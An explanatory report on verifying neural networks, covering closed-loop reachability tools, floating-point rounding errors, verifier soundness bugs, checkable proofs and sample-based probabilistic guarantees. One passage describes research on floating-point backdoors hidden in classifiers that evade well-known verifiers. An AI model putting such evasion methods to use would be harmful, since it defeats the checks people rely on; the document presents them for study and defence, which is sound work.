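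The analysis also checks for collisions only once per second. If two aircraft fly head-on at 1,200 ft per second each, they get 2,400 ft closer between checks, and one could cross the other's 1,000-ft-wide unsafe circle in less than half a second. Bak and Tran say that known methods could extend the proof to the time between checks by enlarging the sets. Checking once per second doesn't affect the collisions they found, because those aircraft were already too close at the moment of a check.

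Backward search with rounding is also fast compared with earlier work. A forward analysis of Horizontal CAS, a similar system with smaller networks, took 227 processor hours with both speeds fixed at single values. At the same speeds, Bak and Tran proved the rounded ACAS Xu system safe in 61 seconds, or about 2 processor hours on their machine. However, the forward analysis can include sensor errors, imprecise turns and pilot delay.

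### Closed-loop tools in 2026

ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition for tools that analyse physical systems, has a category for machines with neural network controllers. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) applied four tools to 12 benchmarks, whose networks have at most a thousand units and five hidden layers. The largest controller interface has 12 inputs and 6 outputs, although the networks of one advisory system produce nine scores. By comparison, tools can verify some properties of image classifiers with 138 million parameters when the classifiers are analysed on their own.

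Repetition makes the closed loop harder. A controller that runs 50 times in a row is like one network 50 times as deep, with the machine's physics between the copies. The benchmarks that caused the most trouble show other difficulties as well:

| Benchmark | State variables | Controller runs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | CORA proved it in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes, after cutting the start into 1,024 boxes. JuliaReach needed a starting set 1% as wide in each of six variables. |
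| Cart with a balancing pole | 4 | 500 | Only CORA proved it, with the starting set reduced to 40% of its width in each variable. |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | No tool proved it for the full starting set. |

These reductions in width multiply across variables. A set 40% as wide in each of four variables has 2.6% of the original volume, and a set 1% as wide in each of six variables has a trillionth of it.

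The docking benchmark has a small network and linear physics, and its simulated trajectories look stable, but CORA's computed set grew uncontrollably. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the safety property, which is nonlinear because its speed limit rises with the distance to the other spacecraft. The starting set also leaves little margin, since the speed at its worst corner is 0.396, within 2% of the limit of 0.403. JuliaReach could prove the property with half the range of starting velocities.

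The benchmark most like ACAS Xu is VerticalCAS, which advises pilots to climb or descend and switches between nine small networks. Its starting set is only 4 ft high, with four possible vertical speeds. The tools proved two of the four cases safe and found collisions in the other two, assuming the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations. If the pilot always makes the worst choice, only one case is safe. CORA and JuliaReach have no built-in support for switching between networks, so their developers wrote special programs for this benchmark.

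How a controller is trained can make it easier to verify. In a robot navigation task, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller trained the standard way and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of states. CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 640 boxes for the standard controller and 25 for the set-trained one.

The tools proved and disproved essentially the same cases as in 2025, but two other papers from 2026 report progress. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) extends branch and bound from a single network to the whole closed loop. Its program, CLIPPER, joins all the time steps into one computation and propagates linear bounds back to the starting state, which preserves the links between steps. When a bound is too loose, CLIPPER can split a unit in the network or the range of a state variable, including at an intermediate time.

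CLIPPER solved ten of 12 cases from the 2025 competition, compared with eight for CORA and seven for the next best tool. It verified six of the eight properties that hold and computed reachable sets for the four cases in which the property fails, but it did not solve the quadrotor or the docking case. It returns each set as a box aligned with the coordinate axes, so it loses precision when the set rotates, as the set of intruder positions does during a turn.

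These tests used a simplified, discrete-time version of each system. Random sampling indicated that two cart controllers and one pendulum controller miss their targets in this version, although three ARCH-COMP tools had proved that they meet them in continuous time. The networks are the same, so the difference comes from how the model handles time.

*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) combines forward and backward analysis. The method computes forward for most of the encounter and backward from the unsafe states for the last few steps. The system is safe if the forward sets avoid the unsafe states throughout and don't overlap the backward set where the two meet. For a model car with 50 steps, 47 forward and 3 backward, the method was up to seven times as fast as forward analysis alone for a single property, because it avoided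 the last forward steps, when the sets are hardest to handle. For a simple cart that forward analysis could already verify in 2 to 3 seconds, the backward work made the method three to five times slower than forward analysis alone.

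## What a verification result does not cover

A proof that two aircraft stay apart applies to a mathematical model of the system, which includes a network that computes with real numbers, equations for how the aircraft fly, and a specified set of encounters. The actual system can differ from this model, and the program that produced the proof can have bugs. Simulation has some of the same weaknesses, although it can run the actual software.

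### Rounding

Most verifiers treat the network as a formula over real numbers, but an aircraft's computer usually stores numbers in floating point and rounds after every operation. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 significant binary digits, or about seven decimal ones.

The difference between exact and 32-bit arithmetic is large for the network with a spike one-millionth wide. With a = 0.5, the spike starts at 0.5, peaks at 0.5000005 and ends at 0.500001. An exact set method can prove that the network's output is never negative. But the nearest 32-bit numbers to 0.5000005 and 0.500001 are off by about 0.00000002 and 0.00000001. To the right of the spike, the three terms should cancel, but these rounding errors leave a small remainder, which a 32-bit program multiplies by 2,000,000 to return −0.12. The proof is correct for the formula, but the program returns a negative number on nearly half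 of its inputs. An engineer who runs it on ten random inputs has a 99.9% chance of seeing at least one negative output. In 64-bit arithmetic, the error would be less than a billionth.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can exploit floating-point errors. Starting from synthetic images, they found inputs to a trained network that contradict a complete verifier's robustness claims. They also built networks for which an incomplete verifier gives wrong results. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports contradictions for unaltered test images, within the certified region.

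The order of additions can also change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 when computed from left to right, while 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. In 64-bit arithmetic, both give 1. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built sums like these into a network that recognises handwritten digits, where they trigger a backdoor that changes the network's answers. One version, triggered by the number format, classified 98.11% of test images correctly in one format and 0.11% in the other. Another is triggered by the order of additions, which depends on the software library, the processor and the number of images processed at once. In PyTorch on a graphics processor, this version classified 98.11% of images correctly in batches of ten and 0.11% one at a time.

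Szász and his colleagues tried ten configurations of well-known verifiers on 100 test images. None reliably detected the backdoor triggered by the number format or the best hidden of the three triggered by the order of addition. This last backdoor, however, never activated in the eight computing environments they tried. For computers that always add in the same order, they suggest running bound propagation with the same order, precision and rounding rules as the deployed program, so that the result covers the deployed network. This could work for an aircraft computer that always runs the same compiled code.

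Simulation avoids the problem only if it also runs the deployed program in the deployed environment. To simulate millions of encounters quickly, an engineer would evaluate them in large batches on a graphics processor, while the aircraft evaluates them one at a time.

These backdoors require an attacker, but Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, also measured the effect on ordinary networks. The certifier in these tests certifies that an image keeps its classification within a given distance if the winning score leads every other score by more than a slope bound times the distance. Earlier researchers had formally verified this certifier, which computes in exact arithmetic. Murray still found false certificates on three ordinarily trained image classifiers, but only for distances between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the standard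 distances, from 0.14 to 0.3, a search found none among the test images.

Murray then altered the digit classifier by adding a million to every unit in the last hidden layer and cancelling it in the output layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic the large intermediate values cause large rounding errors. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, the search found a nearby image that the network classified differently. The same attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%.

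Murray's certifier requires the winning score to lead by an extra margin that bounds the rounding error over the whole region around the image. It rejected every certificate that the search had refuted and took milliseconds per image. It lost few valid certificates except on CIFAR-10, where extra measurements before deployment recovered most of them. ERAN, an older tool that also accounts for rounding, lost most of its certificates on most of the networks compared.

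Another approach is to apply general software verifiers to the code that implements the network, including its floating-point operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports results for eight such verifiers on 912 tasks. In the basic configuration, ESBMC settled 162 tasks correctly, made no mistakes, and ran out of time or memory on the rest. CBMC settled 371 correctly and wrongly reported a violation in 121 others.

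### Bugs in the verifier

Verifiers are complicated programs, and an error in one can make its result wrong. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (NeurIPS 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each have about 20,000 lines of code. A false "holds" is hard to notice without a counterexample. In the 2023 verification competition, the verifier Marabou reported "holds" for every problem in a benchmark of vision transformers, and no tool found a counterexample. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

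Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, trained networks to have known counterexamples that attacks would struggle to find. For each chosen input, they picked a random point near the edge of the allowed region and trained the network to misclassify it by a small margin. In every round of training, they also attacked the network and trained it to classify the attack points correctly. They kept training on attack points from up to 300 recent rounds, because otherwise fixing one weakness tended to reopen others.

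The benchmark includes only planted counterexamples that a much stronger attack failed to find, even with 1,000 starting points, 5,000 steps from each, and a second set of attack methods. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks. The benchmark also includes ordinary problems so that developers can't assume that every property fails.

They tested four verifiers and found bugs in three:

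- α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT reported "holds" for false properties of two networks with average-pooling layers, which replace blocks of values with their averages. Both tools relied on the same library, auto_LiRPA, which assumed that neighbouring blocks always sit exactly side by side. The developers have since fixed it.
- The 2023 version of Marabou reported "holds" for 29 of 30 false properties on three networks. Its developers suspect the connection to an external solver, but the exact cause is unknown. The 2024 version made no such mistakes, although it doesn't support transformers.
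- PyRAT made no mistakes on the networks it supports.

The pooling bug shows why agreement between tools can be weak evidence. Two tools that share a library can make the same mistake, and comparing their answers will not reveal it.

The competition has since adopted a version of this benchmark. Every problem in the benchmark had a counterexample in the 2025 edition, so Kaulen and colleagues treat any "holds" result as a likely bug. In 2026, according to Ladner and colleagues, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked the required counterexample. Agate, an early prototype, had 955 such answers, NeuralSAT 94 and nnenum 58, while α,β-CROWN and CORA had one each. These counts overstate the number of false proofs because they include missing counterexamples. They can also miss false proofs, because a false proof counts as wrong only if another tool produces a valid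 counterexample.

Rounding complicates even this check. Until 2026, the organisers accepted counterexamples that violated the property only if a small tolerance was allowed, so one tool could correctly prove a property, another could submit a counterexample to it, and both could be counted as right. A counterexample can now refute another tool's proof only if its input lies exactly within the specified set and the network's computed output violates the property without any tolerance.

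### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can also write down its proof for a much simpler program to check. Take the two-input network from the section on passing sets through a network, with the property that the output y is at most 2.5. When both units are active, y − 2x₁ = 0, and x₁ is at most 1. If y were above 2.5, y − 2x₁ would be above 0.5, because 2x₁ is at most 2, and this contradicts the equation. The proof for this case is just the number 2, the multiplier that the checker applies to the limit on x₁. A full proof lists all the cases and their multipliers, and the checker only has to multiply, add and confirm that no case is missing.

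*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) added checkable proofs to the verifier Marabou. If rounding errors lead to a false "holds", the check fails and the user gets a warning. However, the checker was itself a C++ program that used floating-point arithmetic, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out.

*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) combines Marabou with a logic solver and writes proofs in a standard format, which an independent checker verifies in exact arithmetic. More than 99% of the proofs passed. In one case, PICID wrongly reported that the property held, and the proof marked the steps that could have caused the error. The proofs don't cover Marabou's preprocessing, which converts the network and the property into equations, and the tool handles only ReLU networks.

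Proofs can be very large and slow to check. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes methods for removing facts that the verifier derived but never needed. The best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and checking 30% to 88% faster, while adding 7% to 20% to the verification time. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) describes a method that first verifies a simplified network whose behaviour covers that of the original. It writes a proof only after this succeeds, which avoids wasted attempts. No improvement is likely to keep every proof short, because short proofs for all true properties would imply that NP equals coNP, which most researchers in complexity theory don't expect.

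The fastest verifiers use methods that are harder to document in such detail. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* therefore proposes a shorter format that records only which units are active or inactive in each case. Its checker, about 800 lines long, solves a linear program for each case. In experiments on 400 problems across 16 networks with up to several thousand units, it was much faster than earlier checkers. But it relies on a commercial solver, Gurobi, so an error in Gurobi could still cause it to accept a false proof.

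A checked proof applies only to the real-number formula unless the statement it proves includes rounding. PICID's proofs use real arithmetic, so a checker would accept a proof that the spiked network's output is never negative. *TorchLean* (2026) tries to connect the formula to the floating-point computation by defining networks inside the proof assistant Lean, with explicit rules for rounding and checked certificates. Its guarantees still depend on the hardware following those rules.

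### Physics, pilots and intruders

Bak and Tran's 32-minute proof for fast ownships applies only when sensors, pilots and intruders behave ideally, so it does not cover an encounter with even one late turn.

A verification tool can include departures from the model, such as sensor error, a varying turn rate or a delayed pilot response, if the assessor sets limits on them. It enlarges the set of measurements by the largest sensor error before passing the set to the network, and lets the turn rate vary within a range when it computes the motion. For a delay, it keeps a branch for each time at which the pilot might respond.

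The network in the lane-keeping car from the previous section corrects half the measured offset every second. With a measurement error of up to 0.1 ft, the range of possible offsets halves each second and then widens by 0.05 ft on each side. It settles at 0.1 ft on either side of the centre instead of shrinking to zero. This is the true worst case, because a constant error of 0.1 ft would hold the car 0.1 ft off centre.

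Small uncertainties about an aircraft's motion grow with distance. If a pilot starts a 3-degree-per-second turn at any time within five seconds and levels out when the system reports that the conflict is over, the final heading can vary by 15 degrees. After another 30 seconds at 600 ft per second, the possible positions are up to 4,700 ft apart. An intruder that can accelerate sideways at 1 ft per second squared, about 3% of gravity, can be 1,800 ft to either side of its predicted path after a minute. Sets this wide also cross more boundaries between advisories, so the number of branches grows. If the assessor lets the intruder turn as sharply as the ownship, the property may be false, because a fast intruder could chase the ownship.

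Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, measured how much tightness is lost by passing sets forward. They compared the star-set tool NNV with their own method, which solves an equation for the worst case on a grid of states. The test case was a rover that steers around an obstacle with errors of up to half a metre in its position. NNV's set of unsafe starting states was 1.9 times as large as the grid method's after half a second and 3.2 times as large after 2.5 seconds. The grid method took about 27 seconds on a graphics processor, while NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores. However, the grid had 100 points for each of three variables, and at the same resolution seven variables would need 100 trillion points.

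Simulation can include random delays, sensor noise and manoeuvring intruders with little extra computation, but it still relies on equations of motion and assumed distributions. It can also miss the worst case. In another rover test, Lin and his colleagues simulated 10,000 runs from each starting state with random position errors. The simulations missed many unsafe states, even though the estimates had stabilised after a tenth of the runs. Independent random errors tend to cancel out, but a collision may require errors that all point the same way, which a real sensor with a constant bias can produce.

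Lin and his colleagues also studied an aircraft that follows a runway's centreline using a network that estimates its position from camera images. They based the error limits on the network's errors on test images. With limits that covered 99.68% of these errors, they proved that the aircraft would stay on the runway for 20 seconds, but with limits that covered 99.7%, the original controller was unsafe. If the network made one independent estimate per second, there would be about a 6% chance that at least one of 20 estimates had an error outside the 99.68% limits. Most such errors would probably do no harm, but the proof wouldn't cover them.

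### Properties of images

An engineer can describe an input set for collision avoidance with ranges for five variables, but it is much harder to describe "every image of a wet runway at dusk" as ranges for thousands of pixels. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) lists deriving safety specifications for learned components among the main obstacles to using them.

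Researchers usually prove something simpler, that the classification of one image stays the same if each pixel's brightness values change by at most a small amount, such as 2 levels out of 255. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 brightness values, the proof can cover about 10²¹⁴⁷ digital images, far too many to test individually. This means an attacker who can make only such changes cannot alter the classification.

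Nearly all the images in the verified set are the original with faint noise, and most ordinary changes lie outside the set. If the camera turns slightly and the edge of a painted line moves by one pixel, some pixel values might change from 80 to 230, when the set allows a change of only 2. The proof also doesn't show that the classification is correct. If a network mistakes a truck for open sky, there can still be a valid proof that small changes won't alter its answer.

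Researchers often combine verification with sampling by reporting certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that a tool has proved robust. One CIFAR-10 classifier in the 2026 competition had an accuracy of 83.54% and a certified accuracy of 66.04% for changes of up to 2 levels. Another, trained for changes of up to 8 levels, had 57.19% and 35.49%. The proofs cover only the test images and the allowed changes to them. Extending the percentages to new images requires a statistical argument, as with any sample.

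Some benchmarks describe more realistic changes. One from the competition uses an indoor scene to test whether a classification stays the same when the camera moves by a tiny amount, for example 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees. The input set is built from the range of values that each pixel takes during the movement. Because it treats every pixel as independent, the set also includes combinations of pixel values that no camera position produces.

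Generative models can describe larger changes with few variables. A generator is a network trained to produce realistic images from a short list of numbers. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) trained one to produce runway images from an aircraft's position and heading, plus a few variables for differences in appearance. Joining the generator to the control network gives a single network with only a few inputs, which tools for ordinary closed loops can analyse. The analysis guaranteed that the aircraft stays on the runway from a large region of starting states.

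The guarantee covers only images the generator can produce. If it never learned to generate puddles, the proof doesn't cover images with puddles. The same study proposed a recall metric, which measures how much of the range of real images a generator covers, and used it to compare two generators. A better score means a smaller gap, but it doesn't identify the missing images. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that there is still no established way to mathematically model the range of images a system might encounter.

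Engineers can test single decisions by running the real network on real photographs, which avoids the gap between generated and real images. In a closed loop, however, the next image depends on the network's last command, so a simulator has to render it. Lin and his colleagues also based their error limits on runway images from the X-Plane flight simulator, so those limits may be too small for a real camera.

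## Guarantees computed from samples

An engineer who can't describe every runway image as a set can still draw images at random and run the network on them. Some methods use these runs to compute a probabilistic guarantee that the network's outputs stay within a region. Unlike a proof, the guarantee allows the outputs for a small share of inputs to fall outside the region, and it has a small chance of being wrong about the size of that share.

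### The largest of n outputs

Suppose a network returns one number, and higher values are more dangerous. An assessor draws n inputs independently from some distribution and uses the largest output as an upper bound.

To see what this bound is worth, consider the fraction e of inputs with the highest outputs. If at least one of the n samples comes from this group, then at most a fraction e of all inputs can produce an output above the largest sampled one. All n samples miss the group with probability (1 − e)^n. The assessor can therefore claim, with confidence 1 − b, that at most a fraction e of inputs exceed the bound whenever

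(1 − e)^n ≤ b

With e and b both equal to 0.001, this takes 6,905 samples. The 3/n bound for runs without a failure comes from the same formula, but here the assessor doesn't have to fix a limit on the output in advance.

Increasing the confidence by lowering b to one in a million only doubles the number of samples, to 13,809, while lowering e to one in a million raises it to 6.9 million.

The guarantee puts no limit on the outputs of the remaining 0.1% of inputs. The network with a spike one-millionth wide returns zero on all 6,905 samples in 99.3% of runs. The assessor then reports that at most 0.1% of inputs give an output above zero. This is true, but the output reaches 1 inside the spike.

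A region that makes up 0.1% of the input space can also be wide in every variable. With five variables, a box that spans a quarter of each range fills 0.25⁵ of the space, or just under 0.1%. For an ACAS Xu network, such a box could cover encounters across 275 ft per second of ownship speed and a quarter of the range of every other variable. For a colour image with 3,072 brightness values, a box that spans 99.77% of each range fills less than 0.1% of the space.

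As with the 3/n bound, the required number of samples doesn't depend on the network's size or number of inputs, and the guarantee covers only the distribution the assessor sampled from.

### What the confidence refers to

In the assessor's statement, the 99.9% coverage is the share of inputs, under the chosen distribution, for which the network's output stays below the bound. The 99.9% confidence describes the draw of samples, since the network is a fixed function whose true maximum does not vary.

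If 1,000 assessors each drew their own 6,905 samples from a network with continuously varying outputs, about one of them would report a bound that the output exceeds for more than 0.1% of inputs. That assessor could not detect the problem from their own results.

The risk of error adds up over many claims. If an assessor made a separate claim at 99.9% confidence for each of the 186 ACAS Xu problems in the competition, the chance that at least one claim was wrong could be as high as 17%. Keeping the overall confidence at 99.9% would take about 12,100 samples per problem.

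### Fitting a set to the samples

Most networks have several outputs, and a safety property may depend on all of them. In the scenario approach, the assessor chooses a shape with adjustable parameters, such as a box, and finds the smallest version that contains every sampled output. The assessor then asks how many future outputs will fall outside it.

A shape with more parameters can fit the samples more closely, so it is more likely to leave out other outputs. Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues (2024), in *SAVER*, give a sufficient number of samples for a shape with k parameters, provided that the fitting problem is convex:

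n ≥ (1.582/e) · (ln(1/b) + k)

At e = 0.001, each additional parameter therefore takes about 1,582 more samples. With b also at 0.001, the requirements are:

| Fitted set | Parameters | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| A single threshold | 1 | 12,510 |
| A box around the five scores of an ACAS Xu network | 10 | 26,748 |
| An ellipsoid around the same five scores | 20 | 42,568 |
| A box around 8.3 million outputs of an image network | 16.6 million | 26 billion |

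For a single threshold, the general formula requires almost twice as many samples as the largest-of-n bound, which gives the same guarantee with 6,905 samples.

SAVER, a Python toolbox, avoids the growth in parameters by reducing every output to one number, its signed distance from a user-specified safe set. The distance is negative inside the set and positive outside. If the largest sampled distance is zero or less, the guarantee holds for that set. Otherwise the toolbox reports how far to enlarge the set.

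The toolbox also offers a method based on the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality. It estimates the whole distribution of distances to within a chosen error, using ln(2/b)/(2·error²) samples. For an error of 0.001 and the same confidence, it requires 3,800,452 samples, compared with 12,510 for the scenario approach.

Sivaramakrishnan and her or his colleagues' example shows what the additional samples provide.

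The test network has four inputs, two layers of ten units and two outputs. Its inputs come from a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values so often that it has no average. Both methods confirmed that at least 99.9% of outputs fall within a distance of 20,000 from the origin, and then reduced that distance as far as their samples allowed. The scenario approach stopped at about 16,200 because it must include the most extreme of its 12,510 samples. The other method reached about 770.

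However, the smaller radius has a weaker guarantee than it appears to. The toolbox picks the radius that contains 99.9% of the sampled outputs, but this estimate can be off by 0.1 percentage points, so the true share may be as low as 99.8%.

Both methods treat the network as a black box, so they also work on a closed loop. In another test, a simulated aircraft starts 5 metres from a runway's centreline and steers by noisy camera images. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues required it to be within 1 metre of the centreline after 100 metres of taxiing in at least 90% of runs, and it failed. The scenario approach showed that a limit of 2.25 metres could be guaranteed at the same level, which takes only 126 runs. The guarantee covers only that starting position and that kind of noise.

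### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction starts from a prediction and uses held-out samples, which played no part in making it, to work out how large an error margin it needs. The procedure is:

1. Choose a score that measures how far the prediction is from the network's actual output.
2. Compute the score on m new random inputs, called the calibration samples.
3. Sort the scores and use one of the highest as the margin.

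If the margin is the highest score among 999 calibration samples, a new input's score has a 99.9% chance of staying within it. The new score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, and it exceeds the margin only if it ranks highest.

That 99.9% is an average over all the calibration sets the assessor might have drawn. The coverage for the set actually drawn may be lower. By the largest-of-n formula, 37% of calibration sets of this size give a margin that covers less than 99.9% of inputs.

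Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, therefore use a two-level guarantee, which gives the coverage and the confidence separately. If the margin is the highest score, the confidence is 1 − (1 − e)^m, as before. They use the second-highest score, so that one extreme sample can't determine the margin. The confidence is then

1 − (1 − e)^m − m·e·(1 − e)^(m − 1)

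With 8,000 calibration samples and e = 0.001, this is 99.7%.

A single score can also cover many outputs at once if it is the largest error over all of them. The number of samples required then doesn't grow with the number of outputs, although the margin may become wide.

### Networks too large for star sets

NNV, the star-set tool that verified the ten ACAS Xu encounters, now has a conformal mode for networks that its sets can't handle (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026, *NNV3*). NNV trains a small surrogate network to imitate the large one and computes the surrogate's reachable set. It then runs both networks on calibration inputs, uses conformal prediction to bound the difference between their outputs, and enlarges the reachable set by that bound.

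Suppose the surrogate's output provably lies between 2 and 5 and the margin is 0.3. The large network's output then lies between 1.7 and 5.3 for at least 99.9% of inputs, with the stated confidence. If outputs above 6 are unsafe, NNV returns "holds". The surrogate's bounds are proven, but the conclusion about the large network is not, because the enlarged set may leave out some of the network's outputs.

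Tumlin and colleagues tested this mode on TinyYOLO, a network that detects objects in images. They used 9,230 calibration samples, the number the formula above requires for 99.9% coverage at 99.9% confidence. NNV returned "holds" for three properties chosen at random from 72, in about two minutes each. Tumlin and colleagues present this as a feasibility test.

The surrogate can itself become too large. For segmentation networks, which assign a label to every pixel, Hashemi and colleagues wanted to allow changes to whole images, but NNV ran out of time or memory on the surrogates. They instead compressed the large network's outputs to fewer dimensions and replaced the surrogate's reachable set with the convex hull of up to 4,000 sampled outputs (the smallest convex region containing them). Conformal prediction then bounds how far other outputs lie from the hull, and no step in this version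 proves anything about all inputs.

They reported these sizes and guarantee levels, with HRNetV2 using a simpler method without a hull:

| Network | Images | Parameters | Calibration samples | Coverage | Confidence | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNet1 | lung X-rays | 14.8 million | 8,000 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 5.6 min |
| UNet2 | OCTA-500 medical scans | 5.5 million | 8,000 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 9.8 min |
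| BiSeNet | street scenes | 12.5 million | 8,000 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 18.3 min |
| HRNetV2 | street scenes | 65.9 million | 921 | 99% | 99.7% | 3.5 min |

BiSeNet is the network with 8.3 million outputs, for which a box fitted by the scenario approach would take 26 billion samples.

The 99.9% coverage applies to changes drawn at random from the allowed set. But researchers usually study small image changes because an attacker might choose the worst one. An attacker with access to the network can search for the 0.1% of changes that the guarantee leaves out.

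### Mapping the safe regions

A single coverage figure for a whole input set doesn't show where the bad inputs are. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, set out to list the safe regions. Doing this exactly is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logic puzzle, which is generally thought to be harder than finding one. Their program, ε-ProVe, uses samples instead:

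1. Draw 3,500 random inputs from a box and run the network on them.
2. If all of them are safe, list the box as safe. If all of them are unsafe, list it as unsafe.
3. Otherwise, cut the box in half and repeat with each half, until the boxes reach a minimum size.

In 1942, the statistician S. S. Wilks published the underlying result about the largest of n samples. Marzari and colleagues wanted 99.9% confidence that every listed box is at least 99.5% safe. This takes 1,379 samples for one box and about 3,200 per box for 10,000 boxes at once, so 3,500 per box leaves some margin. The margin is useful because each test carries a small risk of wrongly listing a box, and the program usually tests more boxes than it lists.

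They also proved that the list covers a minimum share of the safe region. If boxes at least k times the minimum width can fill the safe region, the share is at least ((k − 2)/k)^d for d inputs. With k = 100, this lower bound is 90% for five inputs and 64% for 22.

On one ACAS Xu network, ε-ProVe found 2,462 safe boxes in 27 seconds, covering 97.47% of the input set for one property. The safe share estimated from a million random samples was 99.25%. On another network, ε-ProVe classified the whole input set as safe in 0.4 seconds, and a formal verifier confirmed this. For a small network with two inputs, it computed a safe share of 78.5% in 0.4 seconds, while an exact method took 234 minutes to compute 79.1%.

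The 99.5% level is loose because unsafe inputs are rare. On the first ACAS Xu network, they make up about 0.75% of all inputs. Each listed box may be up to 0.5% unsafe, so the boxes could contain nearly two-thirds of all the unsafe inputs and still meet the guarantee.

Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, point out that ε-ProVe can produce so many boxes that it runs out of memory. Their newer program, RF-ProVe, takes candidate boxes from a collection of decision trees trained on sampled inputs. It then draws ln(b)/ln(1 − e) new inputs from each candidate and keeps the box only if all of them have the desired output. The new inputs are necessary because RF-ProVe chose the box based on the outputs of the old ones. RF-ProVe skips this test when a box already contains enough training samples, which the formula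 alone doesn't justify.

Other work applies probabilistic verification to linear bounds (*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, 2025) and to networks with memory (*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

### Answering "holds" without a guarantee

BoxRL-NNV and SobolBox, both by Das, also estimate output bounds from samples, but they don't attach a coverage or confidence to them. BoxRL-NNV draws 20 Latin hypercube points per input variable, or 100 for an ACAS Xu network, then runs a local optimisation from the most promising point to push the bounds outwards. If no output within the estimated bounds would violate the property, it returns "holds".

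If the 100 points were independent, the largest-of-n formula would give 95% confidence that at most 3% of inputs exceed each upper bound. The local optimisation can only raise that bound, so it wouldn't weaken the claim. However, Latin hypercube points are not independent. The word "holds" also suggests that no input exceeds the bound. Proving this from samples would also require a slope bound derived from the network's weights.

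Das tested BoxRL-NNV on ten properties for each of five ACAS Xu networks. It returned "holds" 20 times, "violated" 15 times and "unknown" 15 times, taking 319 seconds in total. The "violated" results came with counterexamples, but Das did not compare the "holds" results with those of a sound verifier.

SobolBox uses Sobol points instead. It entered the 2025 competition, where other tools could refute its answers, and came last of the seven ranked tools. Kaulen and colleagues report that it gave 1,439 correct answers and 55 that were incorrect or lacked a counterexample.

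It did well on problems with few inputs, solving all 32 in a benchmark with two inputs and all 60 in one with four. On ACAS Xu, it solved 161 of 186 and received one penalty. It did worst on the encoded logic puzzles, where it solved 10 of 100 and received 33 penalties.

### How a wrong "holds" can earn points

In the competition, a tool that wrongly answers "holds" is penalized only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Otherwise it gets the same 10 points as for a proof. A refuted answer loses 150 points, so guessing "holds" raises a tool's average score whenever the chance of refutation is below one in 16.

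Even a counterexample may not be enough. Some counterexamples in 2025 violated the property on the computer that found them but just missed when the organisers ran them again, because of rounding. In the official ranking, these did not count against a tool that had answered "holds". Kaulen and colleagues also calculated an alternative ranking that accepts a counterexample if it comes within one-millionth of a violation. The results for the main track were:

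| Tool | Official score | Alternative score | Penalised answers, official | Penalised answers, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,600.0 | 0 | 0 |
| NNV | 796.4 (5th) | 697.3 (6th) | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 (6th) | 740.8 (5th) | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 (7th) | 529.0 (7th) | 55 | 437 |

Under the alternative scoring, SobolBox has only 1,057 correct answers. All 382 answers that changed were "holds" verdicts on the sentence classifiers. In the official count, SobolBox has 795 correct "holds" answers on that benchmark, but α,β-CROWN found only 433 properties that hold and 647 that fail. PyRAT also found 647 violations, so most of the 382 answers were almost certainly wrong.

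NNV and nnenum changed places because of one benchmark, the CIFAR-100 image classifiers. NNV returned "holds" for 190 of the 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN proved 100 and found counterexamples for 29. NNV's results probably came from its conformal mode, which its developers used for larger networks in the competition. At least 19 of its "holds" results were for properties where α,β-CROWN had submitted a counterexample. NNV received no penalties and the best score on the benchmark under the official scoring, but 19 penalties and a score of zero under the alternative scoring.

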